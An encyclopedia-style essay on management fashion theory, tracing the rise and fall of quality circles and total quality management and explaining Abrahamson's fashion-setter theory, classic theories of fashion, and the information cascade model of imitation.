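# Management fashion theory and the rise and fall of branded concepts

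## What a branded management concept is and how one rises and falls

Management fashion theory, a part of organization studies, tries to explain why named ideas about running companies spread fast, peak and fade. These ideas include quality circles, total quality management and business process reengineering. Each filled business magazines for some years and then mostly dropped out of them, after many firms had spent money and working hours on it. Scholars in the field have used quality circles as a case most often, partly because they rose and fell so quickly.

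### Quality circles

A quality circle is a small group of workers from the same workshop who meet regularly to find ways to improve the quality of what they make. Circles began in Japan in the early 1960s, under the Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers. Cole (1991), in *Strategies For Learning*, a comparison of Japanese, American and Swedish industry, describes the usual arrangement. Five to eight members meet for about an hour a week, learn some simple statistics and problem-solving routines, choose a problem in their own area and work on it. They take their solution to management, which decides whether to act; the members have no authority to carry it out themselves. American firms that adopted the idea dropped much of the statistics and spent more time on skills such as running a meeting.

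Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, counted the articles on quality circles listed each year in ABI Inform, a database of business periodicals. The number rose steeply in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back to its starting level by 1986. Abrahamson also measured the thickness of the proceedings that the International Association of Quality Circles, a body of practitioners and consultants, published after its annual meetings. Their thickness rose and fell in much the same way.

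Use by firms seems to have followed a similar path, though the numbers should be treated with caution. Abrahamson cites a 1982 New York Stock Exchange survey which found that nearly a third of US organizations with more than 500 employees adopted circles between 1980 and 1982. Edward Lawler and Susan Mohrman estimated that 90% of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies, adopted them in the same period. A later survey by Castorina and Wood found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that took up circles in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987. If both Fortune 500 figures are right, the number of these companies using circles fell from about 450 to fewer than 90 in about five years.

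Cole reads the stock exchange's survey differently, as showing that 15% of firms with 500 or more employees had started circles, and 22% of those with more than 5,000. Only 27% of the companies surveyed replied. The figure of 22% of very large firms is hard to reconcile with 90% of the Fortune 500, so the height of the peak is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Part of the problem is that a company with one circle in one plant counts as an adopter. When Cole surveyed 236 adopters in 1985, only 24% had more than a quarter of their workforce in circles. The speed of the rise is clearer than its height, since 74% of the circles running in the larger firms in spring 1982 were less than two years old.

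Membership of the circle association grew from 110 in 1978 to 5,751 in 1984 and then barely changed. It was still 5,605 in March 1988, well after the articles had become scarce. That year the association celebrated its tenth anniversary under a new name, the Association for Quality and Participation, which left out the word "circles". Circles did not collapse in Japan. New registrations there rose until 1984, when almost 30,000 circles signed up in a year, and by early 1987 the Japanese union had about 250,000 registered, so the American decline was not simply due to something inherent in circles.

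### Techniques, names, fads and fashions

A *management technique* is a way of running an organization or its employees, such as having workers meet to solve quality problems. A *branded concept* is a technique, or a bundle of techniques, that people promote under a distinctive name, such as "quality circle" for those meetings. A firm can keep the meetings and drop the name, or take the name and very little else. In the late 1970s, Cole attended company presentations of "participation" programmes that, apart from the rhetoric, consisted mostly of lockers near the work sites or a recreation scheme.

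A concept's *popularity wave* is the rise, peak and decline of attention to it. Researchers usually measure it by counting the articles about the concept each year, which is easy and lets them study attention from decades ago. By Abrahamson's count, employee share ownership went through three such waves between 1914 and 1986.

Calling a popularity wave a *management fashion*, in Abrahamson's sense, makes a claim about its cause as well as its shape. A fashion is a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by promoters such as consultants and business publishers, that a technique leads rational management progress. "Rational" means that the technique is an efficient way to reach an important end, and "progress" means that it improves on what managers did before. The belief cannot stay attached to one technique for very long, because management would no longer seem to be progressing if the same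 technique led the field for decades.

Many writers use "fad" and "fashion" interchangeably. Sociologists who separate them tend to do so by mechanism: a fad spreads when organizations imitate one another after chance events, while a fashion comes out of an ongoing market in which some people supply new ideas and others look for them. Dale, Elkjaer and colleagues (2001), in *Fad, fashion and fit*, instead distinguish them by how deeply an organization adopts the idea. A fad is a vague new idea that users greet with enthusiasm and may soon drop. It becomes a fashion once the organization has spent time and money changing how it behaves, and reaches "fit" when routines, budgets and procedures have changed enough to keep the technique in place. They put quality circles on the border between fad and fashion, and admit that loose definitions, especially of fashion, made the sorting difficult.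 Their scheme is useful for describing how far a firm has gone with an idea, but the distinction by mechanism is better for explaining why a concept falls.

### Total quality management

Total quality management, or TQM, had a longer history and reached further into the firms that adopted it. *The History of Quality*, published by ASQ, the American professional society for the field, starts its modern history with Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories, who began applying statistics to production processes in the mid-1920s. To use his main tool, the control chart, workers measure a few items from the line at intervals and plot the average. Some scatter is normal, but a point outside limits calculated from that scatter (by convention, three standard errors either side of the long-run mean) is a sign that something specific has gone wrong, perhaps a worn tool, and should be investigated. Workers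 can therefore catch problems during production, whereas inspection only sorts good products from bad at the end.

During the Second World War the US armed forces sponsored courses in these methods for their suppliers. Most of the programmes ended when the war and the contracts ended. W. Edwards Deming, a government statistician who had championed Shewhart's methods, found a more receptive audience in Japan, as did the quality expert Joseph Juran. Japanese manufacturers needed to overcome a reputation for shoddy exports. They went beyond inspection and worked to improve every process in the company through the people who worked in it. According to ASQ, American manufacturers at first attributed Japanese success to price and responded by cutting costs and restricting imports. Chief executives only later concluded that they were losing on quality. Ahire, Waller and Golhar likewise trace the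 American turn to TQM in the 1980s to foreign, especially Japanese, competition.

The name "total quality management" appeared in the mid-1980s. Van der Wiele, Williams and Dale (2000), in *Total Quality Management*, note that its promoters had only a few success stories to cite, including Xerox, Motorola and Hewlett Packard, along with the Japanese example. Official backing helped the concept spread. In 1987 Congress established the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award for American companies, and the first ISO 9000 standards, which set international requirements for quality management, appeared the same year. Large customers then pressed their suppliers to get certified.

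A firm that took TQM seriously asked customers what they wanted and turned the answers into measurable targets. It formed teams of people from different departments to work on recurring problems, such as late deliveries or billing errors, and trained them to collect data and look for causes before proposing a solution. Employees charted the performance of their own processes, and the firm expected them to keep making small improvements indefinitely. The firm might also work more closely with its suppliers on the quality of parts, or score itself against the Baldrige criteria. Quality circles could survive as part of such a programme.

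Hackman and Wageman (1995), in *Total Quality Management*, described TQM as "something of a social movement" in the United States, but the mood in the press had already begun to turn against it. According to Van der Wiele and colleagues, critics complained from the early 1990s that TQM returned too little for what it cost, that it was an excuse for streamlining and that it made companies look inward. Kolesar, in *Partial quality management*, reports that prominent winners of quality prizes were in severe business difficulties and that Florida Power and Light had ended its quality programme. Business process reengineering arrived in the same years. Michael Hammer and James Champy, in their 1993 book on it, told managers to redesign work processes from scratch, whereas TQM had asked for steady improvement of the existing ones.

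Some commentators have been declaring TQM dead since the 1990s, while others insist that it is in good health. *Have the Reports of TQM's Death Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Madsen, 2020) reviews the dispute, and Ogland and Evans (2026), in *Total Quality Management*, still ask whether TQM is "dead or alive."

### Other causes of a bell-shaped curve

Abrahamson argues against defining a management fashion only by the rise and fall in a technique's use. If a regulator required every factory to use a technique and later withdrew the rule, its use would follow a bell-shaped curve for reasons unrelated to fashion. Wartime quality control in the United States came close to this. The military wanted it and paid for it, and most of the programmes ended when the contracts did, although the statistics were as sound in 1946 as they had been in 1944.

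Abrahamson's other example concerns the *performance gap*, the difference between how an organization performs and how its managers want it to perform. A change in a firm's surroundings opens a gap, and managers adopt a technique that helps to narrow it. Then the surroundings change again, the gap narrows by itself, and managers no longer need the technique. For example, a company that starts a scheme to retain scarce workers may reasonably drop it in a recession. One can add that a technique may also decline because it has closed the gap itself, in which case the decline is a sign that it worked.

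Performance gaps seem to affect how popular management ideas become. In *The Emergence and Prevalence of Employee Management Rhetorics*, Abrahamson used yearly article counts from 1875 to 1992 to test two explanations for why the popularity of whole schools of employee management changes. One is that popularity follows the size of performance gaps across organizations, and the other is that it follows long upswings and downswings in the economy. The results suggested that the two explanations complement each other.

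Firms also give up techniques for purely local reasons. Hill (1986), in *Quality Circles in the UK*, followed British circle programmes over time and found 40% of them clearly still running. The rest had ended mainly because a site closed or laid people off, or because senior managers did not support the circles. Most respondents in firms where circles had ended still thought the technique could be valuable. Site closures are unlikely to reflect disappointment with circles or the appeal of a newer technique. Weak support from senior managers is harder to classify because it could reflect either.

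None of this explains the American quality-circle wave very well. No regulator ordered firms to hold circle meetings. Japanese competition on quality, the gap that had made circles attractive, had not gone away by 1986, since American companies were turning to TQM in response to the same competitors. The remaining possibilities are that managers moved on to something newer or that they found circles did not work.

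The timing suggests that quality circles may have declined because their novelty wore off. Most circles were under two years old in 1982, and the number of articles about them fell after 1983, so adopters had little time to learn what circles did for quality. While circles were still spreading, a trade writer wondered in *Caution Quality Circles Ahead* whether firms would throw them on the "trash-heap" with earlier programmes such as job enrichment. Cole reports that by the mid-1980s people were openly calling circles a fad and discussing what would come next, and many companies had moved on to self-managing teams. In *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999) found that writing about circles was emotional and enthusiastic as they gained popularity and became more reasoned and qualified as they lost it.

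That last finding can also support the other side, because disappointing results would be expected to make the tone more sober too. There were practical reasons for disappointment. In the trade column *Quality Circles*, Godfrey blames American companies for starting circles at the bottom without first building the structure to support them, so that even first-level supervisors often saw them as a threat to their authority. A manager who closes down circles that supervisors are blocking is responding to results. The two explanations are just as hard to separate for TQM, because the complaints about poor returns and the arrival of reengineering came within a few years of each other.

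Competing explanations of management fashion differ over whether results or novelty drives a concept's rise and fall. Telling which is right requires knowing which firms dropped the concept and when. If results drive the curve, firms that gained from the concept should keep it however old it gets, and firms that gained nothing should drop it. If novelty does, even firms with successful programmes should leave once a newer concept appears.

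## The view that promoters produce fashions

Abrahamson, an organization scholar at Columbia University, developed the best-known explanation of management fashions in papers published in 1991 and 1996. He argues that consulting firms, management gurus, business publications and business schools, which he calls *fashion setters*, produce fashions by competing to tell managers which technique is currently the most advanced. Managers listen because the people they answer to expect them to keep improving.

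### Four ways for a technique to spread

Most earlier research on how innovations spread assumed that innovations benefit their adopters. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, Abrahamson (1991) objected that this assumption makes it hard to ask how inefficient techniques spread or why organizations reject efficient ones. Researchers who accept it would have to interpret the rapid spread of quality circles as evidence that they worked, and their decline as evidence that firms had found something better or no longer needed them.

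Abrahamson sorted the possible explanations by asking two questions. Does the pressure to adopt come from outside the group of adopting organizations, for example from a government or a consulting firm? And do organizations adopt by imitation? The answers give four cases:

| | No imitation | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters drive the spread themselves | Efficient choice | Fad |
| Outside bodies drive the spread | Forced selection | Fashion |

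The standard assumption is efficient choice, in which managers know what they want, can tell which technique will achieve it, and adopt that technique. In forced selection, a body with power over the organization makes it adopt a technique, whatever its managers think of it. In a fad, organizations in the same group copy one another. In a fashion, they follow outsiders whose business is promoting techniques. Fads and fashions both depend on uncertainty, since a manager who could measure what quality circles would do for the plant would have little reason to care what others did or recommended.

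Each process can also run in reverse, and the curve has the same shape in all four cases. Firms that chose a technique for its efficiency drop it when it is no longer efficient. Firms that adopted one under pressure drop it when the pressure stops, as happened with most of the wartime quality programmes in the United States. In a fad, firms drop a technique because others are dropping it, and in a fashion, they drop it because its promoters have turned to something else.

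A concept often spreads for several reasons at once, as TQM did. A manufacturer losing customers to Japanese rivals had a plain business reason to work on quality. A supplier whose largest customer demanded an ISO 9000 certificate had little choice. A company that took up TQM after its managers had read about the winners of the Baldrige award was closer to following a fashion. A yearly count of articles on TQM combines all of these cases.

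The mix of successes and failures may also change as a technique spreads. O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998), in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations*, used the 1991 paper to explain why firms keep merging and downsizing although, on the evidence they cite, most downsizings and many mergers disappoint. They suggest that the first firms to adopt a strategy often do so to solve a problem, and gain from it. Later adopters copy the solution without noticing that their situation is different. They may also gain less because their competitors already have it. Failures can then outnumber successes, even though the strategy worked for the first adopters. A researcher who averages over all adopters and concludes that the strategy "does not work" would be giving some of them bad advice. The same could be true of quality circles, which may have done well where senior managers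 and supervisors supported them and badly elsewhere.

### A standing demand for new techniques

Abrahamson's 1991 paper described fashion as something that promoters make, but, as he later admitted, it did not explain why so many managers gain and then lose interest in what promoters launch. His 1996 paper, *Management Fashion*, explains this with two social expectations, which he calls *norms of rationality* and *norms of progress*.

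The idea of norms of rationality comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan. Investors, employees, customers and others with a stake in an organization expect its managers to pursue important ends by the most efficient means. Often nobody knows which means are the most efficient, and people may disagree about the ends as well. Managers then have to look rational, which in practice means using techniques that the people around them already believe to be rational. A technique's name helps, because anyone who hears that a factory runs "quality circles" learns both that its managers care about quality and that they have a recognized method for improving it. Without such techniques, an organization may lose its stakeholders' support and is more likely to fail, so it can be sensible for a manager to adopt a technique even if it does nothing for quality.

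Norms of rationality alone would produce stability. Once everyone had accepted quality circles as the rational way to improve quality, managers could keep using them indefinitely without criticism. Abrahamson therefore adds norms of progress, the expectation that managers will use new and better techniques over time. This progress has no fixed end point, and the standards for "better" change. Quality may be the main concern in one decade, and speed or flexibility in the next. He compares this with science, where researchers expect their understanding to keep improving by standards that they also keep revising.

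Changing standards complicate the contrast between novelty and results. Suppose a technique improves quality as much in its tenth year as in its first, but managers have come to care more about speed. They may drop it for performance reasons even though it has not become any worse.

Norms of progress also require managers to use something new, but a new technique can look like a violation of tried and tested rules, and stakeholders may take it as a sign of bad management. In Abrahamson's theory, fashion setters have to persuade everyone that a particular departure from the rules is an improvement. This is why he doubts that fashions simply emerge from managers' inventiveness.

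If norms of progress create the market for management fashions, countries with stronger norms should have more fashions, and shorter ones. Abrahamson offers this as a first test of the theory. He expects the United States to stand out because Americans see people as adaptable and look to the future, and he cites the large American market for self-help books as another sign of this outlook. The contrast between American and Japanese quality circles is weak evidence for the proposition. Japanese firms were still registering large numbers of circles after American firms had begun to abandon them, but weak norms of progress are an unlikely explanation, since Japanese manufacturers had made continuous improvement a principle. Japanese circles also had the support of a national organization from the start. A proper test would compare many techniques across many countries, using a measure of the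 norms that does not depend on the fashions themselves.

### How promoters made TQM

The sociologist Paul Hirsch had studied how publishers, record companies and film studios turn the work of artists into mass fashions. Their scouts pick a few manuscripts or songs from a great many. Editors and producers then rework these for the market, and the companies advertise them and court critics. The public decides what becomes a hit, but it can choose only from what the industry releases. Abrahamson applied this scheme to management, where it has four stages: creation, selection, processing and dissemination.

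*Creation* means inventing a technique or reviving an old one. Managers may well do most of the inventing. Abrahamson quotes the organization theorist Jay Galbraith, who knew of no new form of organization that theorists had invented; theorists watched what practitioners did and gave it a label, such as "matrix organization". Fashion setters can also be inventors, and people often credit Deming and a few others with inventing TQM. Crediting them with the whole package seems too generous, because Shewhart's control charts and the Japanese company-wide approach were both much older, and much of what was new in the mid-1980s was the name and the packaging. This fits Abrahamson's theory, in which a technique only has to look like an improvement on what came before, so a forgotten idea can serve as well as an original one.

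*Selection* is the stage at which promoters decide which techniques to back. Abrahamson acknowledged in 1996 that virtually nothing was known about it. He supposes that it begins when competition increases, customers become fussier about quality, and managers want something that will help but don't know quite what. Promoters dimly sense this want and try out various techniques. When one catches on, managers get a clearer idea of what they like, and promoters see what to offer next. He compares this to the car industry in the 1980s, when some buyers took to cars with rounded bodies and designers made the following year's models rounder still.

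On this view, quality circles prepared the market for TQM. They had shown that American managers would pay for help with quality, and the obvious next product was a programme that covered the whole company instead of a few volunteers in a workshop. Abrahamson calls such a run of related fashions a *fashion trend*. He cites an older argument that a fashion which can go no further in one direction jumps to a different one, so that when car bodies cannot get any rounder, they might start to get wider. In hindsight, it is easy to see reengineering as such a jump. Once a quality programme covered every process and every employee, there was little left to add, and the next concept asked managers to discard the processes and start again. It is doubtful, though, that anyone could have used the theory in 1988 to forecast what would come after TQM.

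*Processing* turns the chosen technique into a *rhetoric*, Abrahamson's term for the spoken and written case for using it. Promoters have to persuade managers that some goal is urgent, that the technique is the most efficient way to reach it, and that it improves on what they do now. They often make the goal seem urgent by frightening managers with failure and tempting them with stardom. Their evidence ranges from tested theories to stories about companies that are doing well. Job enrichment, an earlier fashion for making jobs more varied and responsible, had solid research behind it. Abrahamson parodies the success stories as the argument that Japan had quality circles during its economic miracle, so an American firm that installs them can sit back and wait for an American miracle.

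TQM's promoters relied heavily on stories. They used Japanese competition to make the goal urgent and a handful of admired companies to show that the method worked. These stories were weak evidence for managers because they left out companies that had done the same things without success. When prize-winning companies later ran into trouble, this was little evidence about whether TQM improves quality, but it considerably weakened a case that had relied on such companies. The way a concept is promoted can therefore make it vulnerable to bad news that a better-supported technique would survive.

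*Dissemination* is the spread of the rhetoric to managers. Consultants, journalists and academics publish in their own journals and magazines, such as the journal of the consulting firm McKinsey, *Business Week* and the *Academy of Management Executive*, while gurus write books. Abrahamson cites a study by Lawton Burns and Douglas Wholey, who found that press coverage of matrix organization was correlated with its adoption by hospitals. This fits his theory, but journalists also write about what hospitals are already doing, so the correlation does not establish that the coverage persuaded anyone.

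TQM had help from outside the usual group of promoters. By setting up the Baldrige award, Congress gave it an official endorsement that no consulting firm could have supplied. Business schools took it up late. In 1994, after critics had been complaining about TQM for some years, the *Academy of Management Review* devoted an issue to total quality. Two of its contributors, James Dean and David Bowen, warned that management theorists would lose credibility if they kept ignoring the subject. Stephen Barley and colleagues had found a similar sequence in writing about corporate culture, where the popular press seemed to shape academic writing rather than the reverse.

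Abrahamson took this lag seriously. He describes fashion setting as a race in which promoters try to sense what managers want, build a case and publish it before their rivals do. Those who are repeatedly late seem to follow progress instead of leading it, and society may stop supporting them. In much of the 1996 paper, he urges his fellow business-school scholars to get involved before this happens to them. More recent work suggests that scholars have become involved. Pollach (2022), in *The diffusion of management fads*, compared several fads in academic and practitioner journals and found that most rose and fell in both at about the same time. She concludes that the two communities take up and abandon fads together, with ideas moving in both directions.

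### The wish to be different, but not too different

Promoters can only sell what managers are willing to adopt. Abrahamson doubts that social norms alone would sustain this demand, and he adds several psychological motives taken from older writing about fashion in clothes.

One reason people follow fashions is that they want to be distinctive without being deviant. The anthropologist Sapir (1931), in *Fashion*, wrote that fashion gives people "adventurous safety", because they can depart a little from custom without being accused of bad taste when others are departing in the same direction at the same time. A manager who starts quality circles in the year when everyone is talking about them can feel like an innovator and still point to hundreds of respectable companies doing the same. The feeling cannot last, because each manager becomes less distinctive as more join in.

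Sapir also made a distinction similar to the one between fashion and forced selection. If dressmakers turn to cotton because silk is scarce, that is not a change of fashion, but it becomes one if they choose cotton for its novelty or if customers keep wearing it after silk returns. He thought the common belief that designers dictate what people wear was wrong. A designer has to guess what people want before they know it themselves, and many designs that the industry promotes fail. Abrahamson likewise does not think that consultants and gurus force fashions on gullible managers, unlike critics who regard the whole business as a swindle.

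Another motive is frustration. People who have been disappointed for long enough become receptive to solutions that promise more than any solution could deliver. American and European managers who were losing ground to Japan in the 1970s and 1980s would be an example, and Abrahamson predicts that new fashions will be more frequent in such periods. Unrealistic hope leads to another disappointment, which makes people receptive to the next fashion. Here too, results and novelty are hard to separate. A firm might get a modest but real improvement from quality circles and still give them up in disgust because its managers had expected far more.

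### Status and collective taste

In *Fashion*, the German sociologist Simmel (1904) offered a more social explanation. People want to belong to a group and to distinguish it from others, and fashion lets them do both. The upper classes adopt a style that sets them apart, and the classes below copy it to look like them. Once enough people have copied the style, it no longer distinguishes the upper classes, so they drop it for a new one and the cycle repeats. This can happen even if the style has no merit, and Simmel thought that many fashions had none.

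Abrahamson and Charles Fombrun described this process among companies instead of classes, and called it a trickle-down process. Managers of companies with high reputations adopt a new technique, which sets them apart. Managers of less admired companies then adopt it to resemble them. The leaders now need something else to set them apart, so new fashions should tend to appear when companies of low reputation have taken up the old ones. If this is right, a technique loses favor because it has spread, and a company at the top may abandon a technique that is working well.

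Simmel added that copying is easiest where it only takes money and concerns only externals. A company can announce a management programme at very little cost, as with the "participation" schemes that Cole saw. This suggests that a name so easy to adopt should quickly lose its value as a mark of status, while a technique that takes years of work to copy should keep that value for longer.

Herbert Blumer, an American sociologist writing in the 1960s, thought that Simmel had the causation backwards. Rüling (2000) compares the classic theories in *Theories of (management?) fashion* and explains that, for Blumer, designs compete, and those that match the direction in which collective taste is already moving succeed. People who work in the same field for years develop similar tastes without any coordination. The elite consists of those who sense the movement first, and their prestige then attaches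 to the design, but they do not make it fashionable by wearing it. This kind of fashion can take hold in any field that changes quickly, where people keep proposing new models and have no agreed criteria for judging between them, and management fits that description rather well.

Rüling regards Simmel's and Blumer's theories as complementary, but they differ on what should happen when a concept declines. If status drives fashion, admired companies should drop a concept after less admired ones adopt it, and keep it for as long as nobody copies them. If collective taste drives fashion, they should drop it when taste in the field changes, whether or not anyone has copied them. The surveys of American quality circles cannot be used to decide between the theories. They found that the largest firms were more likely to have circles than firms with over 500 employees in general, but both theories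 would predict that, and the surveys do not track when individual firms adopted and dropped circles.

### Economic and technical forces

Abrahamson argues that management techniques resemble fashionable hats only up to a point. A hat need only look attractive and modern, while a management technique has to look efficient. Managers also want techniques that actually help them with problems caused by changes in technology and the economy. Abrahamson discusses three sources of such problems.

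The broadest influence on which techniques become popular is the state of the economy. Barley and Gideon Kunda had argued that in long expansions profits depend on investment and automation, so managers want techniques for using structures and technology efficiently. In long contractions investment pays less, and managers turn to techniques for getting more out of employees by improving relations with them. These cycles last about fifty years and may help explain why a whole family of techniques is popular in a given era. Abrahamson's own article counts gave the idea some support, but the cycles are far too slow to account for the rise and fall of quality circles within a few years.

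When unions are more active than managers would like, managers also take an interest in techniques that might keep employees content. Marxist writers go further and regard management fashions as a series of attempts to control a conflict between managers and workers that no technique can remove. In their view, each attempt eventually fails, so managers need another one.

The third source lies inside organizations. Head office can gain control by centralizing decisions, but the divisions then lose their freedom to act. After some years the loss becomes painful, and managers welcome a technique for decentralizing, which restores that freedom but gives up the control. Similar swings may occur between cutting costs and raising quality, or between flexibility and efficiency. Each step could be a reasonable response to problems left by the previous one, even if managers would seem to be chasing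 novelties to a critic who looked only at article counts. This possibility is perhaps the strongest objection to inferring fickleness from the shape of a popularity wave.

In Abrahamson's view, a real problem gives managers only a loose preference for some type of technique, and fashion setters then persuade them that one particular technique is what they are looking for. This is plausible for the 1980s. Japanese competition can explain why American managers wanted something to do with quality, but not why they wanted quality circles in 1982 and TQM by the end of the decade.

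He also uses the mixture of forces to distinguish between good and bad outcomes. If psychology alone creates the demand, fashion amounts to *superstitious learning*, in which managers feel strongly that they have learned what works but are mistaken about the link between their actions and the results. If promoters draw attention to real problems and offer techniques that reduce them, thousands of firms can achieve something closer to real learning. He thinks the outcome depends partly on what researchers do. He reviews proposals that they should examine the natural experiments managers carry out anyway, study unusually good and bad practice as well as averages, and train students to be more critical consumers of management ideas. His later work with Fairchild, on the emotional tone of articles in the upswing, led him to diagnose superstitious learning in the case of quality circles.

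### Objections from both sides

Alfred Kieser, an organization theorist at the University of Mannheim, thought the aesthetic side deserved more weight. In *Rhetoric and Myth in Management Fashion*, Kieser (1997) argues that management fashions consist mainly of rhetoric. Because rhetoric is an aesthetic form, he reasons, theories of fashion in clothes and other aesthetic objects also apply to management. He pictures an arena in which the most important players include writers of management books, their publishers and the organizers of management seminars.

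Much supports this view. Most managers first meet a new concept in a book, article or talk, and because they haven't tried it yet, they have to judge it by how convincing the account is. Hammer and Champy had to persuade readers of their book on reengineering long before those readers could know what reengineering would do for their own companies. A well-told story also takes far less work to produce than a tested theory, and it may sell just as well.

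However, the style of the message does not show that managers respond to it only for aesthetic reasons. Drug companies also advertise with style, but patients still take painkillers because they are in pain. Kieser's argument is strongest early in a wave, when hardly anyone has results to go by. After a few years, a company has its own defect rates and training costs to consider, so a rousing book should matter less.

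Nicolay Worren attacked the 1996 paper from the other direction, in a critical comment in the same journal. Abrahamson's reply, *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* (1996), treats the comment as typical of readers who are indignant at any suggestion that psychological and social forces affect the popularity of management techniques. Other readers had congratulated him on exposing consultants and gurus as people who live off the weaknesses of confused managers. He thought that both groups had missed the point. Management fashions matter, he wrote, because they are "not only sociopsychological phenomena". They also concern real problems and can do real good or harm, such as the layoffs that companies were making in the name of downsizing.

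The indignant position is easy to refute, and the summary of it comes from an opponent. A more moderate critic could accept that fashion has some influence and ask how much. The reply does not answer that question, and the theory makes it hard to answer. It allows for norms, boredom, frustration, status, economic cycles, labour conflict and internal contradictions, so nearly any wave of popularity will coincide with at least one of them. Abrahamson offered nine propositions for testing and said repeatedly that the theory still had to be validated. The theory's breadth makes it more believable as a description of managers, but a wave that fits the theory is weak evidence for it unless the researcher said in advance which force should be at work.

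### Later developments

Research on management fashion grew so quickly after 1996 that some researchers applied the theory to their own field. *Management knowledge in the mirror*, an article in the journal *ephemera*, treats the popularity of this research in the 2000s as itself a fashion, which gave academics something to write about. It also argues that the field cites Simmel and other early theorists only ceremonially. Rüling made a similar complaint in 2000, when he found that much of the literature relied on a common-sense notion of fashion. The charge that the research is a fashion has some force, because scholars who call a technique a mere fashion tend not to question their own judgement in the same way. That does not make the theory wrong, since Abrahamson would presumably agree that a fashionable idea can be true.

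Two decades after the original debate, Piazza and Abrahamson (2020) published *Fads and Fashions in Management Practices*, which they believed was the first comprehensive review of the field. They still see techniques following one another in waves, often unpredictably, and they add newer examples such as agile management, the use of data analysis in personnel decisions, and "beyond budgeting". They ask how well the theory's main arguments have stood up, and they single out the internet and social media as having radically changed how managers find new practices and how those practices spread. This change directly affects the four stages, because Hirsch's model, and Abrahamson's after it, gives a central place to gatekeepers who decide what reaches the public. A consultant who can post to a large following doesn't need an editor's approval, so selection may now happen largely after publication,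 as readers choose what to pass on.

*The Lifecycle of Management Ideas* (Abrahamson and Piazza, 2019) revises the idea of a single rise and fall by adding dormancy and rebirth to the life cycle. This fits techniques like employee share ownership that have come back more than once.

The theory is still better at explaining why fashions rise than when they fall. Rüling pointed out that growth is easy to explain, because a fashion reinforces itself while it spreads, and that a good theory should explain when and why the turning point comes. Norms of progress imply that managers will eventually stop regarding any technique as the most advanced, but they are as compatible with a wave of thirty years as with one of five. The trickle-down argument is more specific, since it ties the turning point to adoption by less admired companies. To test it, researchers would need to know the order in which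 particular firms adopted and abandoned a technique, which article counts do not show.

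## The view that organizations copy one another to learn

A fad, in Abrahamson's sense, spreads without a promoter because organizations of the same kind copy one another. In the models that economists and sociologists have built of this process, the adopters are mostly sensible. A manager who can't tell what quality circles would do for the plant learns something from another company's decision to use them, because that company has its own information. The models show that many such reasonable decisions can together produce a rush to adopt a worthless technique or abandon a useful one.

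### The information cascade

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the best-known model. In an *information cascade*, people one after another rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own private evidence. People in the model have no desire to conform for its own sake and aren't punished for deviating.

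In a simple model, firms decide one after another whether to adopt a technique that is either worthwhile or worthless. The two are equally likely at the start, and a firm should adopt if it thinks the technique is more likely worthwhile than worthless. Each firm has some private evidence, perhaps from a small trial in one plant, which is right 70% of the time. It can see earlier firms' choices but not their evidence. A firm that thinks the two possibilities are equally likely tosses a coin.

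The first firm can only follow its own evidence, so if it adopts, everyone knows that its evidence was good. A second firm with good evidence adopts too. If the second firm's evidence is bad, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and the firm decides by tossing a coin.

Suppose that both have adopted and the third firm's evidence is bad. That cancels the first firm's good evidence, so the third firm's decision depends on how strongly the second firm's adoption suggests that the technique is worthwhile. If the technique is worthwhile, the second firm had a 0.85 chance of adopting: 0.70 for having good evidence, plus half of 0.30 for having bad evidence and winning the toss. If the technique is worthless, the chance was 0.30 plus half of 0.70, or 0.65. The odds are therefore 0.85 to 0.65 that the technique is worthwhile, a probability of about 57%, and the third firm should adopt against its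 own evidence. It would also have adopted with good evidence, so the fourth firm learns nothing new from its choice and is in the same position as the third, as is every later firm. Two rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If the first two firms choose differently, their evidence cancels out and the third firm is in the same position as the first.

For a worthwhile technique, the chance that the first two firms both adopt it is 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595, and the chance that they both reject it is 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195. In the remaining 0.21 of cases they split, and the next pair faces the same chances. After ten firms, the probability that no cascade has begun is about 0.04%. The share of sequences that eventually settle on the wrong choice is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. The figures for a worthless technique are symmetrical, so about one worthless technique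 in four would spread to every later firm.

A firm that ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, and a thousand firms that watch one another do only slightly better. They would do far better if they shared their evidence. The table compares the two for different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy of each firm's evidence | Error of a firm judging alone | Wrong cascades in the long run | Error of eleven firms that pool their evidence and follow the majority |
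|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The waste arises because firms see one another's choices but not the reasons for them. A newspaper report that a large share of big companies has adopted quality circles shows only their choices, whereas a report on defect rates in their plants would let later firms build on what earlier ones had learned. Posen et al. (2020), in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*, likewise warn that copying common practices can spread bad ones under some conditions.

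A respected firm that goes first can make the whole industry's decisions worse. If the first firm's evidence is 71% accurate and everyone else's is 70%, every later firm should follow the first, regardless of its own evidence. The industry then relies on one firm's evidence and is right 71% of the time, compared with 75% when all firms are equally well informed. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that looking for grand causes of a mass movement can be futile when chance events among its early leaders set it off. They also admit that it is often unrealistic to assume a single leader decides everything.

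### Why a little public evidence can end a cascade

Most explanations of conformity imply that it gets harder to break as it spreads. If people punish deviants, or if a standard is more useful when more people use it, each new adopter strengthens the majority. A cascade doesn't get harder to break as it grows, because later firms are only copying and add no new evidence. In the example above, the odds that the technique is worthwhile are about three to one after two adoptions, and they are the same after two thousand.

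Suppose that an unfavourable report on the technique now appears. Every firm can read it, but its accuracy is only 65%, lower than that of any single firm's evidence. The odds that the technique is worthwhile drop to about 1.6 to one. A firm with favourable evidence of its own still adopts, but one with unfavourable evidence now puts the chance that the technique is worthwhile at 41% and rejects it. Choices depend on private evidence again, and if the next two firms both have unfavourable evidence, a cascade of rejection begins. The chance that the report leads to such a reversal is 62% for a worthless technique and 11% for a worthwhile one, so the fragility of the adoption cascade mostly helps to correct mistakes. Any unfavourable report with an accuracy above 57% would make firms in this example consult their own evidence again.

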